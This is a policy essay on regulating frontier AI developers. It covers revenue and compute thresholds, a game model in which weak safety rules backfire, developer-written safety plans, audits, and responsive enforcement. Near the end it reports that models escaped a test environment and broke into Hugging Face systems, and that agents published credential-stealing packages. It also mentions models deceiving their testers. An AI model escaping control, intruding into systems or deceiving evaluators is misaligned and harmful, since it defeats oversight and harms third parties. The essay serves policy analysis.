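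Revenue is an especially bad basis for setting the duties of developers that publish their models' weights. Cedar might give its model away to attract staff and investors. It would then earn almost nothing from the model and belong in the lower tier, even if millions of people downloaded it. Because those people would run their own copies, Cedar couldn't block a user who seemed to be planning an attack, as a company selling access to an equally capable model could.

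SB 53 may also miss companies that modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that downloads a very large open model and strips out its safeguards with a few days of cheap training would probably fall outside that definition. The original developer might be covered, but it can't control what the second company does.

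Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law aimed at large companies might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks from models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of smaller companies had models with these abilities, a second company-level law might cover them. If thousands of people had them, governments might consider strict controls on possessing or using the models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They think it would be better to invest heavily in making vital services such as power and water harder to attack. They also think the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most capable models would bring new dangers first.

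That defence shows that large developers need rules, which few supporters of a single standard would deny, but it does not justify exempting a small developer whose model is just as dangerous. If Cedar and Alder both have models that can hack into hospitals, the case for giving Cedar lighter duties has to rest on cost or on the regulator's limited time.

Regular reviews could help keep the thresholds appropriate. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power and revenue do fairly well by these standards, while safety culture would do very badly. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass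 a new law to change a threshold.

ARI would let the regulator adjust the computing threshold and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. Such a definition would deal more directly with small developers, but it would also bring back the problem that a company can avoid the law by not testing for dangerous abilities. Government testers could solve this for companies that the law already covers. For other companies, the regulator would have to test a model to find out whether the law allowed the regulator to require a test. A simple registration duty for anyone who trains a fairly large model might be enough to solve this, since the regulator would then know whose models to check.

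### Staying just below the line

A threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it. Suppose the stricter duties cost $10 million a year and begin at $500 million in revenue. A company that keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit needs about $33 million in extra revenue to pay for them, so it would make more profit just under $500 million than at $520 million. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, far more companies have 49 employees than 50.

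Frontier developers probably have less reason to hold back revenue. A company that doubles its sales every year goes from $500 million to $533 million in about a month, and few investors would give up that growth to save $10 million. A slower-growing company might delay some invoices until January, but it could not do that for long.

Computing power is much easier to hold down. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations gives up only 1% of the computing power needed to reach 10^26, and the difference in the finished model will be hard to notice. It can also have the model use more computing power to answer each question, which no training threshold counts. A law that covers only developers above 10^26 operations is therefore easier to avoid than one that covers any developer above either that threshold or a spending threshold, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. Requiring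 a developer to cross both thresholds, as ARI does, doesn't help, because the developer can escape by staying below either one.

A company might also split itself into several smaller ones. The three state laws address this by adding up the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American courts and regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They also expect frontier developers to have trouble hiding, since only a few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. But the affiliate rule also means that a laboratory of forty people counts as a large frontier developer if a supermarket chain owns it, while an independent laboratory with the same staff, model and habits does not.

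### How a weak rule on one company can reduce safety

Companies also respond to rules that apply to their business partners. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between two companies. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular market, such as hospitals. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist decides how much to add. They share the revenue, but if either refuses to take part, neither earns anything.

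An earlier draft of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) contains a simpler version of the model that covers only safety. Let *a* be the level of safety that the developer reaches and *b* the level of the finished product. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *b*, and the developer and the specialist share it equally. The developer's safety work costs *a*² and the specialist's costs (*b* − *a*)², so each extra bit of safety costs a company more than the last.

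- The developer's profit is *b*/2 − *a*².
- The specialist's profit is *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)².

With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, because any further work would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so the finished product reaches 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which is lower than the product's existing level. The developer can then do no safety work and leave all of it to the specialist. The specialist's profit almost disappears, but it still earns slightly more than it would by giving up. The developer makes more money than before, and the product ends up less safe.

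| Rule | Developer's safety level | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

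A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before, because the specialist would do too little on its own.

A stronger rule on both the developer and the specialist can double safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company would like the other to do more, but without a law that makes promises binding, neither can trust the other to keep one. If the developer invested extra, the specialist would keep the benefit and add no more than before.

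The full model includes performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general shape, some weak rule on the specialist will reduce safety whenever both companies would find it worthwhile to invest in safety and performance together without regulation. In their model, a rule on the general-purpose developer alone never reduces safety.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. One is that customers are willing to pay for safety, since otherwise there would be no voluntary safety work for the rule to displace. Another is that the specialist can make the AI model safer but not less safe, although the paper acknowledges that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, especially when the weights are open. The analysis also uses no data from real companies, so it shows that a weak rule could backfire but not how often that would happen.

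The two companies differ in their place in the supply chain, not their size. The specialist could be a huge hospital supplier and the developer a start-up, so the model is not a direct objection to tiers. It gives some support to Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for regulating developers over uses, but it also gives a reason to be careful about exempting small developers whose AI models other companies build on. If Cedar falls below every threshold while its customers face a weak safety rule, Cedar can cut its safety work and leave those customers to make up part of the difference.

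## The case for letting each developer write its own safety plan

Tiered rules sort developers into two or three groups, and the companies in a group may have little in common except their revenue. Management-based regulation applies one law to every developer, but requires each to write a plan that fits its own models, staff and customers. Supporters argue that the people who build a model know more about its dangers than any official does, so they should choose the safeguards and officials should check their work.

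### How a planning duty works

Coglianese and Crum recommend a cycle that managers call "plan-do-check-act", backed by audits. At Birch, which sells access to its model online, it might go like this:

1. Birch lists the ways its model could cause serious harm. One entry is that the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers.
2. It decides which tests to run, what result would be too dangerous, which safeguards to add and who can stop a release.
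3. Engineers run the tests and install the safeguards, and managers train the staff who will operate them.
4. Birch checks whether the safeguards work, for example by hiring people to attack them and by reading complaints from users.
5. If someone gets past a safeguard, Birch finds out why, fixes the fault and revises the plan.
6. A regulator or an outside auditor reads the plan and the records and looks for gaps.

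Cedar, the start-up that gives its models away, would go through the same steps and end up with a different plan. Since Cedar can't block people who run their own copies, it would have to take nearly all its precautions before release.

A fixed rule works only if its author knows in advance what will help. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as an input to AI systems. A system can still discriminate by relying on postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban may stop developers from finding and correcting the problem. They also discuss a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing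 at night. This suggestion benefits from hindsight, but a reviewer who knew the company's test routes would have had a better chance of spotting the gap than someone drafting a rule for all cars.

Supporters of developer-written safety plans would keep a few fixed rules where the right response is obvious. For example, a regulator could require chatbots to give details of a crisis line to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

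Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to write their own plans is most useful when companies differ greatly and the regulator cannot easily measure the harm. American meat inspectors relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which rarely reveals microbes, so the government also required meat companies to write safety plans. An official who chats with an AI model for an afternoon is similarly unlikely to discover its dangers.

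Frontier developers, however, differ from one another less than food factories do, because they train similar models by similar methods. Much of Coglianese and Crum's case for variety comes from comparing cars, social media and image-sorting software, and a law on frontier developers would not cover most of these. The speed of change is a better argument for letting developers write their own plans. A rule written in early 2024 about training runs would probably have missed OpenAI's o1, released later that year, whereas a company with a duty to look for new risks would have had to consider it.

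### Evidence from factories and fruit juice

Coglianese and Crum cite two studies in which planning duties reduced harm. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted such duties for toxic chemicals, requiring factories to review their production and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 factories across the country and found that those under the new laws cut their toxic releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report the difference as nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) compared with similar factories.

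That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much the factories released to begin with. It also measures the weight of the releases rather than their danger, and it relies on the factories' own reports. States that adopt planning laws may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how strictly they enforce older rules.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) gives a better sense of scale. It followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced a factory's yearly releases by 11% to 15% on average. But these programmes used a broader mix of measures, including technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and fines for failing to report. The fees and fines changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This is awkward for AI, because planning duties are most attractive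 where harm is hard to monitor, and companies may respond least to fines for missing paperwork in those cases.

The other study concerns the Food and Drug Administration's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (HACCP) rule for juice makers (2001), which the agency adopted after a number of food hazards linked to juice. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) analysed records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in something a rule covers with the change in something similar that it does not cover. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared well with its costs.

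The juice rule was more than a planning duty, however. As FDA (1998) proposed it, the rule combined the plan with a fixed result: processing had to cut the number of dangerous microbes by a factor of 100,000. The study therefore cannot show how much the plans would have achieved alone. Small juice makers also had extra time to comply, and the smallest had until January 2004, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*. That leaves only about five years of data from after the last deadline. (A later deadline would also be a milder concession to Cedar than an exemption, since Cedar would eventually owe the same plan as Alder.)

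Planning cannot remove a hazard that nobody knows how to remove. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account, describes what happened when the FDA applied the same approach to seafood. Sellers had to identify the point in their process where they could eliminate contamination, but there was no such point for oysters eaten raw. Illnesses from oysters had almost doubled by 2011, though other causes may have contributed. AI developers have a similar problem with dangerous behaviour that they can detect in a model but cannot reliably train out. A useful plan for that case has to allow for not releasing the model.

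Coglianese was more cautious about planning duties in his earlier work with Nash. They reviewed four studies of planning schemes, some compulsory and some voluntary, and found effects that ranged from clearly positive to none. In a voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash concluded that such schemes deserve more use but should not be the main method of environmental protection. Many of the experts they consulted believed that the biggest improvements need large investments or a change of business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would bring these about. By the same reasoning, a planning duty might get Birch to fill some gaps in its testing that cost little to fill, but is less likely to make it delay its main product for six months.

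There is even less evidence about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice. Factories pollute every day, so researchers can compare one year's releases with the next, but a plan to prevent a rare catastrophe could be ineffective for a decade before anyone found out.

### Principles first, rules later

A law that requires safety plans still has to specify what they should achieve, and lawmakers must decide in how much detail. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and making them more specific over time. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles,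 and they make it clearer to developers what will satisfy the regulator, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date faster as circumstances change.

Schuett and colleagues would require developers to follow principles at first, with a few specific rules where practice is already settled. Regulators and independent experts would closely watch how each company applied the principles, while the government urgently hired and trained more experts of its own. As officials learned what works, they would replace more of the principles with rules. The pace could vary by duty. A deadline for reporting incidents could probably be a firm rule now, whereas a required method for detecting whether a model deceives its testers might be obsolete within a year.

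Schuett and colleagues say the proposal assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices but that their incentives do not match the public's interests. It also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. That last assumption is more plausible for Alder, which has a large legal department, than for Cedar. The approach also relies most on the regulator's judgement in the early years, when the regulator has the least experience. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

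This timetable follows the maturity of the whole field, not of any one company. In the early years, Alder and Birch would both work under broad principles, although Birch would probably benefit from more detailed instructions. Ten years later, Alder would have to follow the same detailed rules as a newcomer with no safety experience.

Duties about process can also become too rigid. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for specifying oversight processes in great detail, and argues that such regulation covers both too much and too little. If a legislature tells companies exactly how to plan, much of the flexibility that made planning attractive is lost.

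### When a company's promises become law

Some laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives legal force to a kind of document that companies first wrote voluntarily. The choice between "will" and "may" in a framework therefore matters a lot. If Alder writes that it will not release a model that fails a certain test, an official can check whether it kept that promise, whereas Birch can comply without doing anything if it writes only that it may consider further safeguards.

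*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on the wording of OpenAI's framework. It also objects to the framework's treatment of competition, arguing that it makes OpenAI more tolerant of releasing dangerous capabilities. It concludes that the public cannot rely on the framework for protection. OpenAI may do far more in practice than its framework requires, but a court could not hold the company to precautions it never promised to take.

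A law that enforces whatever each company wrote can penalise the careful one. California, for example, can fine a company for violating its own framework. Under such a law, every precise promise adds to Alder's legal risk, so its lawyers will tell it to write fewer. The company may also be able to amend its framework if a promise becomes inconvenient, as several developers have done.

### Companies that cannot plan, or do not want to

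The main objection to management-based regulation is that it relies on the company's own judgement, and regulators worry most about companies with poor judgement. Alder would have written a good plan without being required to, while Birch may just submit a copy of Alder's plan under its own name.

Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that companies may "go through the motions", producing the required documents without changing what they do. Where managers do not care about the aim of a rule, their skill can make things worse. Volkswagen's engineers were skilled enough to write software that recognised an emissions test and reduced a car's pollution only during the test.

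It is unclear how far procedures can make up for managers' lack of commitment. Coglianese and Nash describe research on paper mills in four countries, where managers ranged from enthusiasts who went beyond the law to laggards who resisted even their basic duties. Mills with committed managers had better environmental results. An experienced consultant told Coglianese and Nash that companies get more from a formal management system when they adopt it to manage themselves well than when they are pressured into it. But well-meaning managers may achieve little without any system. If attitudes matter most, a law that requires only procedures will achieve less than its supporters expect.

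Good attitudes may also be harder to sustain in AI companies than in hospitals. A surgeon who skips a check may lose a patient that afternoon, but when an AI engineer skips a test, nearly always no harm follows, and any that does will probably affect strangers months later.

Other companies mean well but cannot carry out the plans they have written. Suppose Cedar's plan is to pause development if a model seems to be deceiving its testers. The signs are ambiguous, and the people best able to interpret them are also trying to finish the model. If the chief executive orders a pause, forty employees need something else to do, investors want to know when work will resume, and the best researchers can take jobs at Birch. Cedar's leaders would be tempted to wait another week for clearer results. Cedar would need months of preparation to keep its promise, because it would have to decide who can order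 a pause, find other useful work for the staff, and hire people who accept that a pause may happen.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research draws a related distinction between reasonable developers in a great hurry, who take fewer precautions than they would like, and unreasonable ones, who are incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. He imagines an unreasonable company where ten employees are seriously worried but can make only changes that need few resources and do not inconvenience their colleagues. A planning law might help those ten by giving them a document to cite in arguments, but their managers would decide what went into it.

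Even leading companies with formal frameworks have trouble with the later steps of the cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes research showing that they often lack a system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. Without one, a company can fail to update its plan after an accident and then have the same accident again.

### Minimum content, internal audit and outside review

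Lawmakers can answer part of this objection by specifying what every plan must contain. The American rules on chemical accidents, as Coglianese and Lazer describe them, require a company to analyse its hazardous processes and rank them by factors such as how many workers each could affect and whether it has gone wrong before. The company must also write procedures for normal operation and for emergencies, certify them every year and arrange an audit every three years. Within these requirements, it can choose its own equipment.

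An AI law could similarly require each plan to cover a list of dangers, state the test results that would stop a release, and name the person who can stop it. Birch could then no longer write "may" throughout its plan. Each added requirement makes the plans more alike, though, and enough of them would amount to a single standard for everyone.

Internal auditors can check whether a company's daily practice matches its safety plan. They examine how the company controls its risks and report directly to the board, so they do not answer to the managers whose work they check. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Arcadia Impact, explains how an AI developer could set up internal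 audit.

Auditors would examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as the controls that prevent theft of the weights), and how managers make decisions. Auditors who look only at how managers make decisions can miss a great deal. Before its 2017 data breach, the American credit agency Equifax had documented procedures for managing risks and handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it had not repaired.

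A company can expand its internal audit as it grows. The British bank Monzo first hired an outside firm to do all its internal audit work, then combined outside auditors with its own staff, and by 2024 did most of the work itself. Cedar could start the same way. For frontier developers, Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. This keeps the most sensitive material inside the company while giving the auditors access to rare technical skills.

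Audits are hard to time because a high-risk area normally gets one once a year, while major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, and faster reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident or a sudden change. Auditors also need to interview staff and read incident records. Otherwise they can confirm that a procedure exists and makes sense, but not that anyone follows it.

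Internal audit will probably help most at a company that wants to find its own mistakes. An unreasonable developer's board can read a damning report and approve the release anyway. Outsiders may also doubt that a company's own auditors are impartial, and a hired firm has a conflict of interest if it hopes to sell the company other services.

Someone outside the company has to judge whether its safety plan is good enough, as well as whether the company follows it. If reviewers only check conduct against the plan, a developer with a vague plan will pass every time, while one with forty precise promises may fail on two of them. American environmental inspectors can arrive unannounced and check both a site's plan and its practice. A meat plant can likewise break the law by having an inadequate plan.

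Judging a plan is harder than checking a record, because experts often disagree about what good management is. But it does not always require access to a company's most sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could make one of its open models dangerous by retraining it. METR made recommendations based on documentation, without access to the model's weights.

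There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could read every plan closely and compare them. If nine companies test for a danger that Birch's plan omits, officials have good reason to ask why. They could later add the test to the minimum content, which is roughly how Schuett and colleagues expect principles to turn into rules. Where an AI system has already caused trouble, Coglianese and Crum would consider closer monitoring, more disclosure of test results, or even requiring the regulator to approve the company's plan.

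## The case for stricter or lighter oversight according to conduct

Responsive regulation adjusts enforcement to how a company behaves, for example by requiring advance approval only from developers whose systems have caused trouble. Alder and Birch would have the same legal duties. If Alder missed a test, an official would phone to ask what went wrong, and after a run of good results the inspectors would come less often. Birch, which has missed several tests, would get monthly inspections, and fines if those didn't help. Supporters hope this will save inspectors' time for the companies that need it, without antagonising those that already take safety seriously.

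### Why companies break rules

Suppose three developers each release a model without a hacking test that the law requires. Managers at the first skipped the test because they expected the fine to cost less than a month's delay. At the second, the chief scientist refused to spend a month on the test because they think it measures nothing useful. At the third, the only engineer who knew how to run the test had left, and nobody noticed the deadline.

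Robert Kagan and John Scholz described these three kinds of rule-breaker (the calculating company, the principled objector and the incompetent) in a 1984 essay on "the criminology of the corporation". They thought a regulator should act like a police officer towards the calculating company, making fines large and likely enough that breaking the rules is unprofitable. It should act more like a politician towards the objector, arguing for the rule but being willing to change a bad one. It should act as a consultant to the incompetent company, teaching its staff to run the test.

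A response that does not fit the reason for a violation can be useless or make matters worse. A fine will not teach a developer how to run a test, and advice is unlikely to change the conduct of managers who understand the rule and have decided to break it. If a developer objects to a test and the regulator fines it without listening, the developer may start to resist everything the regulator does.

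The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite later proposed a slightly different scheme for matching responses to companies. As Baldwin and Black describe it, the regulator negotiates with virtuous companies, deters calculating ones, and stops incompetent or irrational ones from operating, for example by revoking their licences. Kagan and Scholz would instead teach the incompetent companies that Braithwaite might close. Officials could combine the two responses for a developer like Cedar, the start-up that gives its models away, by teaching its staff to run the test and forbidding any release until they had learned.

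Real companies probably do not fall into such types, though, and researchers do not agree on how many types there are. Baldwin and Black mention one scheme with five attitudes towards a regulator, ranging from commitment to disengagement, and a British tax authority that used seven. A popular rule of thumb, from the American businessman and politician Chester Bowles, holds that 20% of companies will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey as long as they expect the 5% to get caught. *Building Better Compliance* points out that Bowles had no systematic research behind these numbers. It also argues that resistance is probably more common where breaches are hard to detect and compliance is expensive, as may well be true of safety testing at an AI company.

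A single company can also belong to several types. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, call companies and their managers "bundles of contradictory commitments" to profit, law and responsibility. They draw on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Some nursing-home managers agreed to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Other executives talked about responsibility but did not act on it. An inspector who had to put Birch into one category would be guessing, because the chief executive might skip a test to beat a rival while the head of security thinks the test is badly designed and the engineer assigned to it doesn't know how to run it.

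Kagan's later work also found mixed motives. For *Motivating Management*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries about why their firms acted on environmental problems. A general sense that inspectors were active mattered far more to them than their own firm's past penalties or news of penalties elsewhere. Small and medium-sized firms worried about enforcement much more than large ones did. If AI companies are similar, a threat of enforcement that worries Cedar may have little effect on Alder.

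### The enforcement pyramid

Under Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, a regulator does not need to classify a company in advance, because it chooses each step based on how the company responded to the last one. Their enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion and warnings, then rises through civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to licence revocation. Officials use each level less often than the one below it, and they move back down when the company starts to cooperate.

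Part of the argument comes from game theory. John Scholz, whose work Ayres and Braithwaite build on, treated regulation as a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or not. If the regulator always trusts the company, the company can cheat without being punished. A regulator that always punishes gives the company no reason to cooperate, and both sides spend their money on lawyers. "Tit for tat" often does better than either approach. The regulator cooperates first, punishes as soon as the company cheats, and forgives it as soon as it stops, so a company that keeps cheating gains from the regulator's trust only once.

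Adjusting oversight to conduct works only if the regulator and the developer deal with each other repeatedly and the regulator notices cheating. Frontier developers release major models often enough to ensure repeated dealings, but detecting cheating is much harder because a skipped test usually leaves no visible damage.

Ayres and Braithwaite think that starting with punishment can make companies behave worse. One nursing-home administrator complained that inspectors criticised everything and never mentioned what the staff did right. Managers who feel insulted may stop volunteering information and start looking for loopholes, and officials then write more rules to close them. When an industry changes quickly, its rules will not yet cover many of the new problems, so a regulator has to rely heavily on persuasion anyway.

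Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, studied 410 Australian nursing homes and found that compliance improved more where inspectors showed trust. But good inspectors may have recognised which homes were about to improve, so the association does not prove that trust caused the improvement.

The mild levels of the pyramid also depend on a credible threat at the top. American state laws provide little threat, since their maximum fines are very small for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A threat can also be too severe to be credible. Baldwin and Black give the example of revoking a major utility's licence, which a regulator can hardly do while people need electricity. If hospitals and government departments came to depend on Alder's model, closing Alder would be almost as difficult.

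Baldwin and Black also point out that after a harsh penalty, the company and the regulator may not trust each other enough to return to persuasion. They add that several regulators may send mixed messages. In England, responsibility for identifying cattle was split between a veterinary service, a payments agency and local councils, so a farmer could be unsure whom to listen to. A developer that answers to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union might get a warning from one and praise from another for the same safety framework.

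Friendly regulators may also start to see things from the company's side. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a role in the process, with legal powers and enough information to object. Critics reply that nobody can be sure whom such groups represent, and that adding another party may halt decisions. In AI, a group judging a developer's security would also need to see material that the developer has good reason to keep secret.

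### Attitudes, scores and inspectors' time

Baldwin and Black think the pyramid gives too little weight to the causes of a company's behaviour. In their version, "really responsive regulation", regulators also respond to a company's "attitudinal settings", meaning how its people understand the rules and which pressures matter most to them. They say regulators should also consider their own powers and budget, whether their methods conflict with each other, whether those methods are working, and what has changed.

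Suppose Birch ignores three warnings. Under the pyramid, the next step would be a fine. But an inspector who talks to the staff may learn that they skip tests whenever a rival announces a launch date, and that they would gladly run them if the rival had to as well. A fine might not outweigh their fear of coming second, whereas making both companies run the test in the same month could remove the reason for skipping it.

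In practice, many regulators turn such judgements into risk scores. Black and Baldwin (2010) explain in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* that the usual method separates the danger of the activity from the quality of the company's management, including its compliance record. Good management can lower the total score and bad management can raise it. Some environmental scores rest mainly on measurements, but financial and food-safety regulators have relied much more on officials' judgement. A score can make an uncertain judgement look more precise than it is, because it leaves out the inspector's doubts.

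The company with the highest risk score may not be the best place to send an inspector. Baldwin and Black argue that regulators should spend their money where it reduces risk most, which depends on how each company will respond. If one company will ignore anything short of a court order, and the regulator can't get one, a month spent teaching another company's staff might prevent more harm.

A company with a low risk score can also go years without an inspection, so the regulator doesn't find out whether it still deserves that score. Scores tend to reflect familiar risks more than new ones. Baldwin and Black therefore recommend adding some random inspections. This would take little work for a regulator with only ten frontier developers to oversee.

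### Past performance and "increased trust" in AI policy

Coglianese and Crum apply the idea to AI policy, writing that the strength of a regulatory leash should reflect past performance, just as a dog that has been aggressive towards children needs a stronger leash at the playground. But their AI example is a training method or dataset that has already caused a model to leak sensitive information, so the bad record belongs to the technology. If Alder and Birch both used that dataset, a regulator would monitor both more closely, however different their staff. To watch Birch more closely across all its models, the regulator would need reason to think that the people who made one mistake will make others.

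The European Union has gone further, but it bases its trust on a company's openness rather than its record. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that adhere to the Code "benefit from increased trust" because they are open about how they comply with the AI Act. The Commission will focus on whether they keep to the Code. It also promised to treat a company as acting in good faith if it needed time after signing to carry out every commitment. Companies that do not adhere to the Code may face more questions and more requests for access to test their models.

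Signing the Code requires only a form and a senior executive's signature, and a company can withdraw at any time. Birch could sign as easily as Alder. The Commission knows less about what non-signatories are doing, which is a better reason to treat the two groups differently than a belief that signatories are more virtuous. This justifies extra questions at the start, but the justification weakens once a company outside the Code has answered them fully. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, so the difference in treatment now has real consequences.

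OpenAI signed the Code, and its case shows how little a signature can reveal about later conduct. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry called RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company may not have broken the law, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems and seems to cover damage to physical property, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a cyberattack by a model.

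The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office extend its increased trust to companies that report all their incidents, and focus on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions. This would at least reward companies for something they had done. It would also help with a basic problem of judging companies by their records, that an honest company can look worse than a secretive one. If one company reports ten incidents and another reports none, a regulator that only counts reports will inspect the first.

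But leniency can make misconduct profitable. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that when harmful misconduct is profitable and penalties are weak, discounts for self-reporting or for having a compliance programme can increase the harm. For example, suppose Birch gains $8 million by skipping a test and has a 50% chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, so skipping the test loses money on average. With a 40% discount for having a compliance programme, the expected fine falls to $6 million, and Birch makes $2 million on average by skipping the test. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep the discount below 20%, so that the expected fine stayed above Birch's $8 million gain.

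### How closer inspection stretches a weak fine

For years, American environmental regulators rarely inspected companies and imposed only small fines, yet most companies appeared to comply. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which a company's record determines how closely the regulator watches it. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out his equations and tested them in a laboratory.

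In a simple version, each company is in either a lightly watched or a closely watched group. Complying costs a company 10 each period, and the company counts a cost in the next period as 95% of the same cost now.

- In the light group, inspectors visit with probability 0.1. A company that they catch breaking the rule pays nothing but moves to the close group.
- In the close group, they visit with probability 0.5 and fine a violator 12. A company that they find complying moves back to the light group.

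The expected fine in the close group is 0.5 × 12 = 6, less than the compliance cost of 10, so a company that considered only the current period would break the rule. But complying gives it an even chance of returning to the light group, where it can break the rule for free until inspectors next catch it.

To find out what that chance is worth, let *L* be the company's total expected future cost when it starts in the light group, and *C* the cost when it starts in the close group. If it complies only while closely watched, then:

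- *L* = 0.95 × (0.9*L* + 0.1*C*)
- *C* = 10 + 0.95 × (0.5*L* + 0.5*C*)

The solution is *L* ≈ 30.6 and *C* ≈ 46.8. The other possible policies all cost more.

| The company's policy | Cost from the light group | Cost from the close group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 200 | 200 |
| Never comply | 78.6 | 120 |
| Comply only in the light group | 200 | 120 |
| Comply only in the close group | 30.6 | 46.8 |

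A company in the close group could also break the rule once and comply from then on. That would cost 6 + 0.95 × 46.8, or about 50.4, compared with 46.8 for complying from the start. Complying today costs 4 more than the expected fine, but it gives the company a chance to leave the close group, which is worth about 7.7.

With these inspection rates, the company would comply in the close group even if compliance cost as much as 25.7. Without the two groups, a fine of 12 could not make it comply at that cost, even if inspectors came every time. The two groups make a weak fine much more effective because the company also wants to avoid staying under close watch.

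However, the company complies only about one sixth of the time. It breaks the rule for ten periods on average before inspectors catch it and move it to the close group, where it complies for two periods before they return it to the light group. If a period is the 110 days or so between major AI models, a developer could release ten untested models over three years before anyone noticed. A clean record in the light group is also weak evidence of compliance, because a developer that always broke the rule would have a 59% chance of getting through five periods undetected.

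People only partly behave as the equations predict. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students choose whether to comply, for real money, under several combinations of costs and inspection rules. In the case most like Harrington's, complying cost 200 and the expected fine under close watch was 150, but compliance gave a good chance of leaving the close group. The theory predicted compliance rates of 0% in the light group and 100% in the close group, but the actual rates were 11% and 63%. Companies may behave differently from students, but the result suggests that some developers would keep breaking the rule even under close watch.

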